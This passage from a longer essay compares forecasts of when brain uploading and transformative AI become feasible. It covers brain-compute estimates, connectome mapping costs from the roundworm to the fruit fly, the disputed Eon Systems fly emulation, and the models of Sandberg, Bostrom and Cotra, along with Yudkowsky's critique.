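| The "basic functional capacity" of the brain | Under 10^15 | Drexler |
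| Human performance on tasks | 10^13 to 10^17 | Carlsmith |
| Human-level ability | 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
| The firing of simple model neurons | 10^17 | Mouse model of 2025, scaled up |
| One person's brain as a spiking network | 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Each neuron's responses, using a compact learned model | 2 × 10^18 | Spieler and colleagues, scaled up |
| One person's knowledge, skills and personality | 10^19 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
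| Each neuron's responses, using a deep network | 10^21 | Beniaguev, Segev and London, scaled up |
| One person's brain with its membrane currents | 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| The complete electrical behaviour of every cell | 3 × 10^23 | Stevens, scaled up |
| One person's brain with its chemistry | 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom |

Estimates for reproducing the brain's abilities go up to 10^17, and estimates for copying a particular person start at 10^18, but a more efficient program would bring the spiking network's estimate into the lower range. The differences between 10^18 and 10^25 are harder to remove because they depend on which biological details a copy must keep to preserve a person's memories and character.

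Sandberg and Bostrom propose an experiment to find out how much detail a copy needs. Researchers would build the most detailed model they can of a small piece of nervous system, then simplify it step by step and note when its behaviour changes. A copy could leave out any detail whose removal had no effect. The experiment has to start with a detailed model that already behaves like the real tissue, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first emulations to include more detail than later ones. The date of the first upload would then depend on one of the larger estimates of the brain's computing capacity, even if a smaller one turned out to be enough.

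## Whether brain scanning has followed the price of computing

In 1989 Merkle thought that by about 1999 computers could analyse a cube of brain tissue 100 micrometres wide without human help, and that between 1999 and 2009 a project could map a whole human brain for less than a billion dollars. Computing got cheaper as he expected, at least until 2009, but scanning didn't keep up. As of October 2026 the largest complete map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, which together have about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many.

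### From a roundworm to a cubic millimetre of cortex

Biologists in Cambridge published the first complete connectome in 1986, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses. Merkle's count of 338 nerve cells probably includes supporting cells. Gerry Rubin, who was a student there, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that by 1971 the laboratory had bought a huge computer to do the tracing. After about two years the researchers realised it was far too weak, so they traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers. Merkle was right, then, that a lack of computing power had held this work back.

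Rubin later helped lead the mapping of the fruit fly at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia. When that project began, he estimated that tracing the fly's neurons by hand would take 250 people two decades, according to HHMI, the medical institute that runs Janelia. Neural networks made the job manageable. In 2018 Michał Januszewski and colleagues at Google used one to trace neurons, with few mistakes, through a block of zebra finch brain about 100 micrometres wide, the size Merkle had proposed.

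In 2020 Janelia and Google published a map of 25,000 neurons, covering about a third of a female fly's brain. Popular Science's *Check out the most complete 3D brain map ever made* reports that the scan has 26 trillion voxels. Merkle's cube would have one trillion at his resolution, so researchers reached his first target for size about twenty years late. People spent about 50 person-years correcting the computer's tracing, and researchers still haven't fully met his condition that the computer work without human help.

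The first map of a whole adult fly brain came from a different scan. Davi Bock's team hardened a female fly's brain in 2013, and by 2018 they had cut it into 7,050 layers and taken 21 million pictures, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Unveil the First-Ever Complete Map of an Adult Fruit Fly’s Brain*. FlyWire, a project in which scientists and trained volunteers correct the tracing online, started work on the scan in 2019 and published the map in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

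Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025; final version in *Cell*, September 2026). *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026), on the partisan news site RedState, relays the paper's figures. Seven electron microscopes ran for more than a year, and people spent 44 person-years proofreading the computer's tracing. At 2,000 working hours a year, proofreading took about half an hour per neuron, compared with four hours for the 2020 map.

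Mammals have much larger brains, and researchers have mapped only small samples of them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the two largest samples, each about a cubic millimetre of cortex. The human sample is 0.00007% of a human brain, and people had fully proofread 104 of its approximately 16,000 neurons.

| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Work by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | About 300 | About 6,200 | Traced everything by hand |
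| Female fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | Over 50 million | Proofread every neuron |
| Human cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2024 | 16,000 | About 150 million | Proofread 104 neurons |
| Mouse cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2025 | 120,000 | 523 million | Proofread a small fraction |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,000 | 124 million | Proofread for 44 person-years |

From the worm to the male fly, the largest complete map grew about 550-fold in forty years, doubling every 4.4 years. Reaching the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take another 19 doublings, or until about 2109 at that rate. This is a weak forecast because it rests on two animals and most of the growth came in the last few years. The next animals to be mapped, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, are the larval zebrafish and *Danionella*, another small fish. Several teams have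 already scanned whole zebrafish larvae, which have about 100,000 neurons each, and are proofreading the results.

### How much data a human scan would produce

The images of the human sample take up about 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 × 10^15 bytes. A brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres has 1.35 million times the volume, so:

1.4 × 10^15 bytes × 8 bits × 1.35 million = 1.5 × 10^22 bits

Merkle estimated that a human brain would need 10^22 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 1.6 to 2.2 × 10^22 bits, so his estimate is within about a factor of two of theirs.

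He got so close because microscopists still work at nearly the resolution he chose. His voxels were 10 nanometres on each side, or 1,000 cubic nanometres. Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Connections in the brain* describes a plan to photograph cortex at 5 nanometres in sections no more than 30 nanometres thick, which makes voxels of at most 750 cubic nanometres. The similarity in voxel size has no bearing on when anyone could afford the scan.

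Merkle planned to discard the images and keep only a "stick figure" of each neuron. Storing all the images on optical tape, at the $10 per gigabyte he assumed, would have cost more than $12 trillion. Storage is far cheaper now, and Zanichelli and colleagues report compression methods that shrink such images by a factor of up to 128. At that rate, the images of a human brain would take up roughly 20 exabytes (20 million terabytes).

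Keeping the images of the female fly's brain has already proved useful. Years after Bock's team took them, researchers used software to work out from the appearance of the synapses which chemical most of the fly's neurons release. If they had had only stick figures of the neurons, they would have had to scan another fly.

### What a connectome costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. The cost fell 165-fold in 39 years, halving every 5.3 years. The computing that $1,000 buys grew about 125,000-fold between Merkle's chip of 1989 and a graphics card of 2025, doubling every 2.1 years, even without adjusting for inflation. Mapping has therefore become cheaper at less than half the pace of computing.

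At $100 per neuron, scanning a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and scanning a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Both figures are probably too low, because mammals have more brain tissue per neuron than zebrafish larvae. A larva has 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres of brain, and a human brain has about twenty times as much tissue per neuron, based on the brain volumes in *Research Report*, a web summary of the 2025 findings.

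In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a more detailed estimate for the mouse brain. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the estimate put imaging at $200 to $300 million and proofreading at $7 to $21 billion. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. The table multiplies those figures by 3,000, the ratio of a human brain's volume to a mouse's, and compares the results with Merkle's plan.

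| | Merkle's plan for a human brain | Wellcome's estimate for a mouse | Mouse estimate × 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopes × years | 3,000 | 100 | 300,000 |
| Imaging | $500 million for microscopes | $200–300 million | $600–900 billion |
| Proofreading | Nothing | $7–21 billion | $21–63 trillion |

Merkle expected each microscope to scan a hundred times as much tissue per year as the Wellcome estimate allows. He also budgeted nothing for people to correct the computer's tracing, and this mistake affected his cost estimate more than the first.

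Proofreading costs so much because a single error can have large effects. If the program joins two axons that merely touch, it gives one neuron all the connections of another. E11 Bio (2024), an organisation developing an alternative method, says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost, but its own breakdown for a mouse implies about 86% to 95%. Newer tracing programs may have reduced this share. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest ones make at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds, which would bring the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging. If that holds for a whole brain, a human connectome would still cost more than a trillion dollars, and imaging would account for much more of the total.

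Cheaper computing has helped some steps of brain scanning more than others. Tracing has benefited most, because cheap graphics processors made it practical to train large neural networks, and better tracing has reduced the hours people spend on corrections. Imaging has improved through better instruments, such as electron microscopes that scan with many beams at once. Cheaper chips do little to speed up cutting tissue or moving a beam across it.

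Many researchers hope that expansion microscopy will replace electron microscopes. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells and spreads its parts far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. The method has reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres, and it allows coloured labels for particular proteins, much like the stains Merkle wanted. Researchers have also shown on a small scale that they can barcode neurons with different combinations of proteins, so that a program can match two pieces of the same neuron across a gap without human help. Like electron microscopy, the method works only on dead tissue, and nobody has built the nanorobots that Kurzweil expected to scan living brains in the 2020s.

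*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. It gives budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. The human budget allows $1.16 per neuron, so on this projection it could cover the map around 2030. But to meet the projection, the cost per neuron would have to halve every nine months, seven times as fast as it has since 1986. At the historical rate, it would reach $1.16 in about 2059. Merkle's billion dollars is worth about $2.6 billion today, or three cents per neuron. The cost would fall to that level in the late 2080s at the same historical rate.

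### The worm after forty years

Researchers have mapped the nervous systems of about ten more worms since 1986, but a wiring diagram still isn't enough to emulate a worm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best models have a simulated nervous system that moves a simulated body and reproduces particular behaviours. They scored models of worms, fish, flies, mice and humans on ten aspects, including plasticity and chemical signalling, and found some aspects missing from every model.

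A wiring diagram leaves out the strength of each synapse, the electrical behaviour of each neuron and the effects of chemicals in the brain, all of which Merkle set aside in 1989. Two neurons with the same shape and connections can respond differently to the same input, because differences in their ion channels may make one fire steadily and the other in bursts.

Chemical modulation is harder still to capture, because many of the chemicals spread through the tissue and act on cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them. A hungry animal and a full one can have the same wiring but respond differently to food. Biologists know of hundreds of such signals but have sensors for only a small fraction.

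Recording the living brain could supply some of what is missing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity, measured as the number of neurons multiplied by how often the instrument samples them, has grown about 100-fold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. That is faster than 32-bit computing per dollar grew over a similar period. The best recordings still cover about half of the worm's neurons, about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, and about a million neurons in a mouse, a little over 1%. Most of these methods sample 1 to 30 times a second, too slowly to distinguish single spikes.

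Recording neurons' activity may not be enough either, because different combinations of synaptic strengths can produce the same activity. A model can therefore fit a recording and still be wrong about the mechanism. To find out which combination is right, researchers have to switch individual neurons on or off and see which others respond. They also need the connectome of the animal they recorded, and such paired data are extremely rare.

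Wiring alone can predict some of what a brain does. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation Report, and colleagues published a model of the female fly's brain in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, and the likely neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that control feeding, and laboratory experiments confirmed many of the predictions. The researchers also used the model to identify circuits for grooming the antennae.

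The model is good evidence that a connectome contains much of what is needed to follow a signal along a short path from a sense organ to a movement. It provides little evidence about uploading. An upload would have to preserve what one animal has learned, but the model's connections never change, and its neurons are silent until someone activates them.

### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

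In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked around and behaved in several lifelike ways. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that he called it the "world’s first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, recounts that a couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. The posts drew millions of views.

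Eon said that its emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The 125,000 neurons are about 90% of those in the 2024 map of the female fly's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues require 90% before they call a model "whole brain", so the claim about size is reasonable if the nerve cord doesn't count. The model has only about three-quarters as many neurons as the map of the male fly, which includes the nerve cord.

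The missing nerve cord is a serious problem for the claim that the emulated brain produced the behaviour. In a real fly, the brain sends commands to circuits in the nerve cord, which coordinate the legs. Without an emulated nerve cord, something else had to turn the brain's signals into steps. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how Eon's brain model could have controlled the body. The company then published an explanation saying it had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body. The explanation angered some neuroscientists even more, and they accused the company of misleading people.

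About two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team responded with an experiment. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination until it moved like a fly, as The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes. A worm has no legs, so the instructions for walking must have come from the training rather than the worm's wiring.

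The experiment shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence for an emulation. It doesn't prove that Eon's brain model contributed nothing, since the two systems were built differently. To show that the brain model mattered, Eon would have to scramble its connections and check that the behaviour broke down, or silence particular neurons and compare the result with real flies. Reviewers for *eLife* judged the evidence for the basic claim of *The digital sphinx* solid but asked for more extensive analysis. One of them called Eon's use of "brain uploading" deceptive.

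Eon had built a simulation with some biologically accurate wiring, by the definition Zanichelli and colleagues use. An upload would also need the memories of one particular fly. The wiring came from a single animal, but the model had no measured synaptic strengths, so it lacked anything that fly had learned and stored in them. Eon says it wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and the Wellcome plan allows five years for the imaging alone.

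The male fly's connectome soon led to similar demonstrations. In September 2026 the developer Alex Wormuth connected a simulation of it to the video game *Doom*, as IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports. Brightness and colour on the screen stimulated the fly's visual neurons, and activity in other neurons made the player move, turn or shoot. Wormuth chose which neurons triggered which command, so the game doesn't test whether the model behaves like a fly.

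### Sandberg's model of when everything would be ready

Sandberg's 2014 model, which dates an upload to when the last of hardware, scanning and neuroscience is ready, draws random values for these inputs in each scenario:

- **Level of detail.** It centres on the electrophysiology level and usually falls within one level of it.
- **Budget for computing.** It lies between $1 million and $1 billion.
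- **Price of computing.** It follows an S-shaped curve fitted to past data.
- **Scanning.** Serious work starts at some time in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about ten years, give or take ten.
- **Neuroscience.** Work on turning scans into running models starts at the same time as scanning, but its duration varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Half of the scenarios that produce an upload do so before 2064. The middle half fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% come before 2040. With an older series of computer prices, the median is 2059. If Sandberg fits a constant doubling time to the price of computing instead of an S-shaped curve, the median moves more than fifty years later, to 2115, because the long-run trend is slower than the progress after 2000.

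Hardware is most often the last requirement to arrive. Scanning comes last in only 8% of the main scenarios because he modelled the development of a scanner on the human genome project, which took about a decade, and set no limit on what scanning could cost. If work is equally likely to start in any of the 30 years, the scanner is ready in about 2040 on average, long before the hardware in most scenarios.

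Given later cost estimates, 8% looks too low. A project with Sandberg's maximum budget of $1 billion couldn't pay for the Wellcome mouse connectome, let alone a human one. If the cost per neuron keeps halving every 5.3 years, even a programme with $100 billion couldn't afford a human connectome until about 2059, close to his median date for the whole upload. If the cost per neuron falls to $1 by 2030, his assumption about scanning will have been roughly right.

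Sandberg also suggests a way to tell which requirement is likely to come last. If it's hardware, researchers should be able to emulate small animals well before people, since smaller brains need less computing. One graphics processor can now simulate a whole insect-sized nervous system, yet nobody has a faithful emulation of even a worm. This is evidence that data and neuroscience are further behind than hardware, though part of the delay may come from a lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

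They recommend starting with worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, in which researchers can record and stimulate most of the neurons and then map the same animal. If researchers learn from this how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, they could apply the same rules to mammals, whose brains they can scan but not fully record. Sandberg gave this understanding the widest range of dates in his model because he knew of no comparable project to base an estimate on. If this understanding comes last, he expects little warning, because a breakthrough could follow decades without apparent progress.

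## How dating uploads differs from dating artificial intelligence

A computer that can run an upload could also run a de novo AI of the same size, so forecasters start both dates from run-time compute, the operations per second that the finished program needs. The forecasts differ because an upload's program must combine a scan of one person's brain with models of its neurons, whereas a de novo AI can use any program that performs the required tasks. Without the scan and the models, an upload can't run on even the fastest computer.

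In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy describes two ways to get such a program. A programmer can write out every step of a task, or a neural network can learn the task by trial and error. Moravec relied mostly on programmers. Later forecasters relied on learning, which takes a great deal of computing before there is a finished program to run, so they used the brain's capacity to estimate a different quantity, the computing needed for learning.

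### Bostrom's range for the brain

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, outlines a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033. He means an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His own estimate of the brain's capacity is structural:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

He counts each bit as one operation and rounds the total to 10^17. He regards this as close to an upper limit, because the brain often needs many neurons to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise. The firing rate is again the doubtful factor, since Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second would lower the total to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

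Bostrom takes Moravec's 10^14 as the lower end of his range. He considers whether the retina might waste more of its capacity than the cortex does, which would make the rest of the brain harder to match than Moravec assumed. He expects the opposite, since evolution has probably optimised a simple task like finding edges more thoroughly than abstract thought. This is a fair answer about waste, but it doesn't address the possibility that cortical neurons do more complicated work than retinal ones.

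The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching 10^14 takes 6 doublings and reaching 10^17 takes 16. With doubling times of 12 and 18 months, the dating formula gives 2004 to 2007 for 10^14 and 2014 to 2022 for 10^17. Bostrom's dates, 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024, are slightly later. They apply to the best machines in the world, and he allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would have computers that fast.

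These were good forecasts. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reports that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14. By 2022 the supercomputer Frontier was ten times faster than his upper figure. He was partly lucky with the upper figure, because he thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. He was less successful with memory, which he expected to be no harder to provide than speed.

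He also noticed a problem with using Moravec's figure to date the first human-level machine. A computer limited to 10^14 operations per second has to replace groups of a thousand neurons with efficient programs. Researchers might have to build a working brain model neuron by neuron before they could learn to write those programs. In that case the first machine would need closer to 10^17 operations per second, and one that needed only 10^14 would come later.

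### Learning in place of a scan

For the software, Bostrom proposes a machine that learns as a child does, from its surroundings and from adults. He rejects systems like CYC, a database of common-sense facts that people had been typing in for over a decade. Besides the hardware, the machine would need the brain's learning rules, a starting structure like a newborn's, and a steady supply of sights and sounds, which cameras and microphones could already provide.

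He thought that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules and that neuroscientists were close to knowing them. He worried more about the starting structure, because if every mental ability depended on its own elaborate inborn circuit, researchers would have to work them all out before the machine could learn anything.

Bostrom's evidence against this comes from brains that develop in unusual ways. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, the tissue became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Young brains can often compensate for damage to the cortex. Much of the cortex therefore seems to be general-purpose tissue that experience shapes, though Bostrom notes exceptions such as the hippocampus, without which people can't form new memories of facts or events.

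He made what he called "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. Like Merkle, he wanted to learn from natural brains without copying a particular one. In his approach, researchers would study how brains learn, and the machine would then acquire its own knowledge.

The ferret experiments, however, make uploading look harder. Like Kurzweil's argument from the size of the genome, they suggest that experience produces much of an adult brain's organisation. An upload has to preserve that organisation, while a learning machine can do without it.

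Bostrom was right to expect progress from learning but wrong about which method would succeed. He thought that backpropagation, which trains a network by tracing its errors back through the connections, worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Engineers later used it to train networks with billions of connections. He had described backpropagation as biologically unrealistic, so its success meant that the software didn't have to wait for neuroscientists to find the brain's own learning rules, a discovery he had dated to 2012.

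In the 2005 postscript he calls uploading "an extreme version of the bottom-up method". He expects mature nanotechnology to make it possible but gives no year. He also estimates the computing power a more detailed brain model would need, using the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate 10,000 realistic neurons on a computer performing 22.8 × 10^12 operations per second. That is 2.3 billion operations per second for each neuron, or 2.3 × 10^20 for the 10^11 neurons he assumes. He gives 2 × 10^19, which would be right for only a tenth of those neurons.

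Bostrom's title and abstract also sound more confident than he was. In 2008 he explained that he had set out the case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that someone could make a case against it. He put the probability of superintelligence by that date below 50%.

### From running a mind to training one

Bostrom's hardware dates cover only run-time compute, the number of operations per second needed to run the machine. A machine that learns like a child at human speed would still need decades to grow up, unless its builders had enough computing power to run it much faster. Its training compute is the total number of operations it performs while learning, so comparing it with run-time compute requires a length of time.

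Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, makes training compute the basis of the forecast. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asks when a project will be able to afford to train a model that could have this effect. She takes 10^15 operations per second as her central estimate for the brain. One of her calculations multiplies this by the billion seconds, or 32 years, that a person might take to reach peak productivity:

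10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

At an estimated 10^24 operations per human lifetime, the Frontier supercomputer could perform a lifetime's worth in under two weeks. The largest published estimate for training a model by 2025 is about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 500 lifetimes, for xAI's Grok 4. If operations alone produced intelligence, engineers would have passed the human level long before 2025.

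Cotra didn't expect 10^24 to be enough. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with a grasp of faces, objects or language that a neural network has to learn. She therefore raised the estimate a thousandfold, to 10^27, and called the size of the increase somewhat arbitrary.

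An upload needs no such training, because the person has already done the learning and the scan records the result. Tracing the scanned images would take about 1.3 × 10^25 operations by Merkle's figures, a fortieth of the largest training run. AI companies already have enough computing power for this, even if it took forty times as many operations as he thought. But they don't have the images, and people would still have to correct the tracing.

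### Cotra's six anchors

The lifetime calculation is one of six hypotheses, which Cotra calls biological anchors, about how much training a transformative model needs. The three she weights most heavily start from the brain's run-time compute. She supposes that a model would need 10^16 operations for every second of human-speed thinking, ten times her estimate for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. She then uses the usual proportions of neural networks to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

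Larger networks need more examples to learn from, and some examples take longer than others. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right, while a model learning to run a research project might have to wait years. Cotra calls this waiting time the effective horizon length and measures it in seconds of human-speed experience. So:

training compute = operations per second of thinking × horizon length in seconds × number of examples

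According to a reader's comment on her later update, the report's median number of examples is 22 trillion. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the average for the shortest of her three ranges, the total is 10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13, or 7 × 10^30 operations. A computer that could finish this training in a year could run over 20 million copies of the model at human speed. A project can therefore have enough computing capacity to run such a model long before it has enough to train one.

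A higher estimate of the brain's capacity also implies a larger model, which needs both more compute per training example and more examples. Cotra estimates that a tenfold increase in run-time compute raises training compute about a hundredfold.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) lists Cotra's medians for the six anchors and the weight she gives each. The table adds the year in which the largest training run would reach each median, starting from roughly 10^23 operations for GPT-3 in 2020. The two growth rates come from Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). They measure how quickly the useful computing in a training run grows, counting changes in spending, hardware prices and methods together. Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth a year, but Epoch AI's later data showed 10.7-fold growth.

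| Anchor | Basis | Median operations | Weight | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's operations up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
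| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | Operations of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures were far too low. She also expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, so her median was 2052, later than the middle of the table suggests. According to Alexander's earlier post *Biological Anchors*, she put the probability of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

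The evolution anchor estimates the computation done by all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history, rather than using the human brain's capacity. Cotra assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had roughly the nervous system of a nematode worm, performing 10^4 operations per second. Over the 10^16 seconds since neurons first appeared, the total is 10^41 operations. She includes this figure in case engineers have to repeat much of evolution's search to find a mind that learns as well as a person. Uploading also avoids this search, because it copies a brain that evolution has already produced.

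The six median estimates of the computing requirement span thirteen powers of ten, but the resulting dates span only 23 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. As with Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, the pace of improvement affects the date at least as much as the choice of requirement.

### How the date moved without a new brain estimate

Two years later, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised its probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that a model that automated most AI research might be enough to transform the world, even if it couldn't do all kinds of scientific work, because progress would then speed up by itself. Such a model could also train on shorter horizons, since programming gives quick feedback. She had also underestimated how much computing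 a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten.

These reasons do not involve Cotra's estimate of the brain's capacity, and neither does most of the error in her 2020 forecast. According to Alexander, she came fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected better training methods to increase the value of each operation by 30% a year, and the actual gain was 200%, a tripling. She based the 30% figure mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, allowed for slower progress on harder tasks, and said this was the part of her model she had thought about least.

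Other people have rerun the calculation with different inputs. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives a median of 2036. Alexander reports that John Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's growth figures into an updated version of the model by Tom Davidson. He remarks that this date matches current expectations, but that agreement doesn't test the model. Nobody can check the estimated computing requirement until a model meets it, and the lifetime anchor already looks wrong. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for five years, the 5 × 10^26 operations of 2025 would be equivalent to about 10^29 in 2020. That is more than ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet no 2025 model had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

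Better methods can't bring uploading forward in the way they can for AI. AI researchers can replace one learning method with another that needs a third of the computing. The builders of an upload can simplify its neuron models, as Spieler and colleagues did for one cell, but they can't switch to a different way of thinking, because the copy must keep behaving like the same person.

### Yudkowsky's objection

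The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was mistaken. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of arguments with imagined forecasters. The first, set in 1988, is with a Moravec who expects "strong AI" around 2010. This is a little unfair to the real Moravec, who expected a supercomputer to have human capacity by about 2010 but humanlike intelligence to arrive in about 2030.

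Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs reveals very little about the amount the other needs. He compares computation to electric power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted the arrival of AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. How much computing an AI needs depends on its design, and nobody knows the design until somebody has made it work. He agrees that people will eventually build human-level AI, since brains show that the problem has a solution, but he denies that this helps anyone predict the year.

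He also doubts that forecasters can treat a new method as equivalent to some amount of extra computing power. If methods improve as slowly as Cotra assumed, a decade of progress is equivalent to only about ten or twenty times as much hardware. In a passage that *Bio Anchors* reproduces, Yudkowsky challenges readers to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program, but only the techniques of 2006. Researchers were then just starting to publish ways to train networks with many layers, so the extra hardware would have helped little.

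One reply is that Cotra's figures weren't meant to pinpoint the design. Training one giant model with the methods of 2020 is an unusually brute-force approach, and Epoch AI suggests reading its date as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives by any route. If somebody finds a design that needs less computation, transformative AI will come sooner. This is a reasonable way to use the estimate, but the date is a bound only if brute force works with roughly the amount of computation Cotra calculated. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could know that, and he expected AI well before her median. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander mentions a bet in which Yudkowsky gave even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

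Readers of Cotra's 2022 post, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, argued over a more specific version of his point. Research that year on the Chinchilla language model had shown that, for a given amount of computing, many networks would perform better if they were smaller and trained on more data. One commenter pointed out that an animal can't easily get more data, because it would have to live longer or take in information faster. Evolution may have made brains large to compensate. Engineers can collect more text instead, so a network much smaller than a brain might reach human performance.

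Another commenter replied that a larger network learns more from each new example, and that learning quickly from little data is much of what people mean by intelligence. Both could be right, since a small network with a huge library might do most human jobs but learn new ones more slowly than a person does. The right network size then depends on which ability the forecaster has in mind.

Alexander's verdict in 2026 is mixed. AI has improved fairly predictably as companies have used more computing power, without the complete change of approach that he took Yudkowsky to be predicting. That counts against the claim that computation is no guide. But Yudkowsky had also reasoned that AI would come before the 2050s either way, because people would find better methods if existing ones were that slow. Existing methods turned out to be fast enough, so his expectation of an earlier date holds up better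 than Cotra's median. The record supports using computing power to track AI progress, but gives much less support to using the brain to estimate how much computing power AI will need.

The objection hardly affects uploading. An upload has to do what the brain does, in much the way the brain does it, so the brain's capacity at the chosen level of detail is part of the specification. For AI designed from scratch, that capacity is only an analogy for what is needed. Forecasters therefore have a better reason to use brain estimates for uploading than for AI, although the estimates only help predict when the hardware will be available.

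### The forecasters' assumptions compared

The table lists what each forecaster's plan requires. Kurzweil has two rows because he dated human-level machines and uploads separately. The other rows are for human-level or transformative machines.

| | What they copy | What somebody must measure | Where the software comes from | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | The abilities of nerve tissue | The computing that matches a retina, and the brain's relative size | Programmers, who add one ability at a time | The year $1,000 buys 10^14 instructions per second |
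| Merkle | The brain's working principles, or its small parts as a fallback | Every connection in one brain | Research on brains combined with research on programs | No date for AI; the price of image analysis dates the map |
| Kurzweil, machine | The methods of each brain region | Typical circuits in each region | Reverse-engineering, and by 2024 trained networks | Working software in 2029, after the hardware |
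| Kurzweil, upload | One person's brain | All details that matter to that person | A scan, plus a working simulation of human intelligence | Scan, simulation and 10^19 calculations per second, then time to perfect the procedure |
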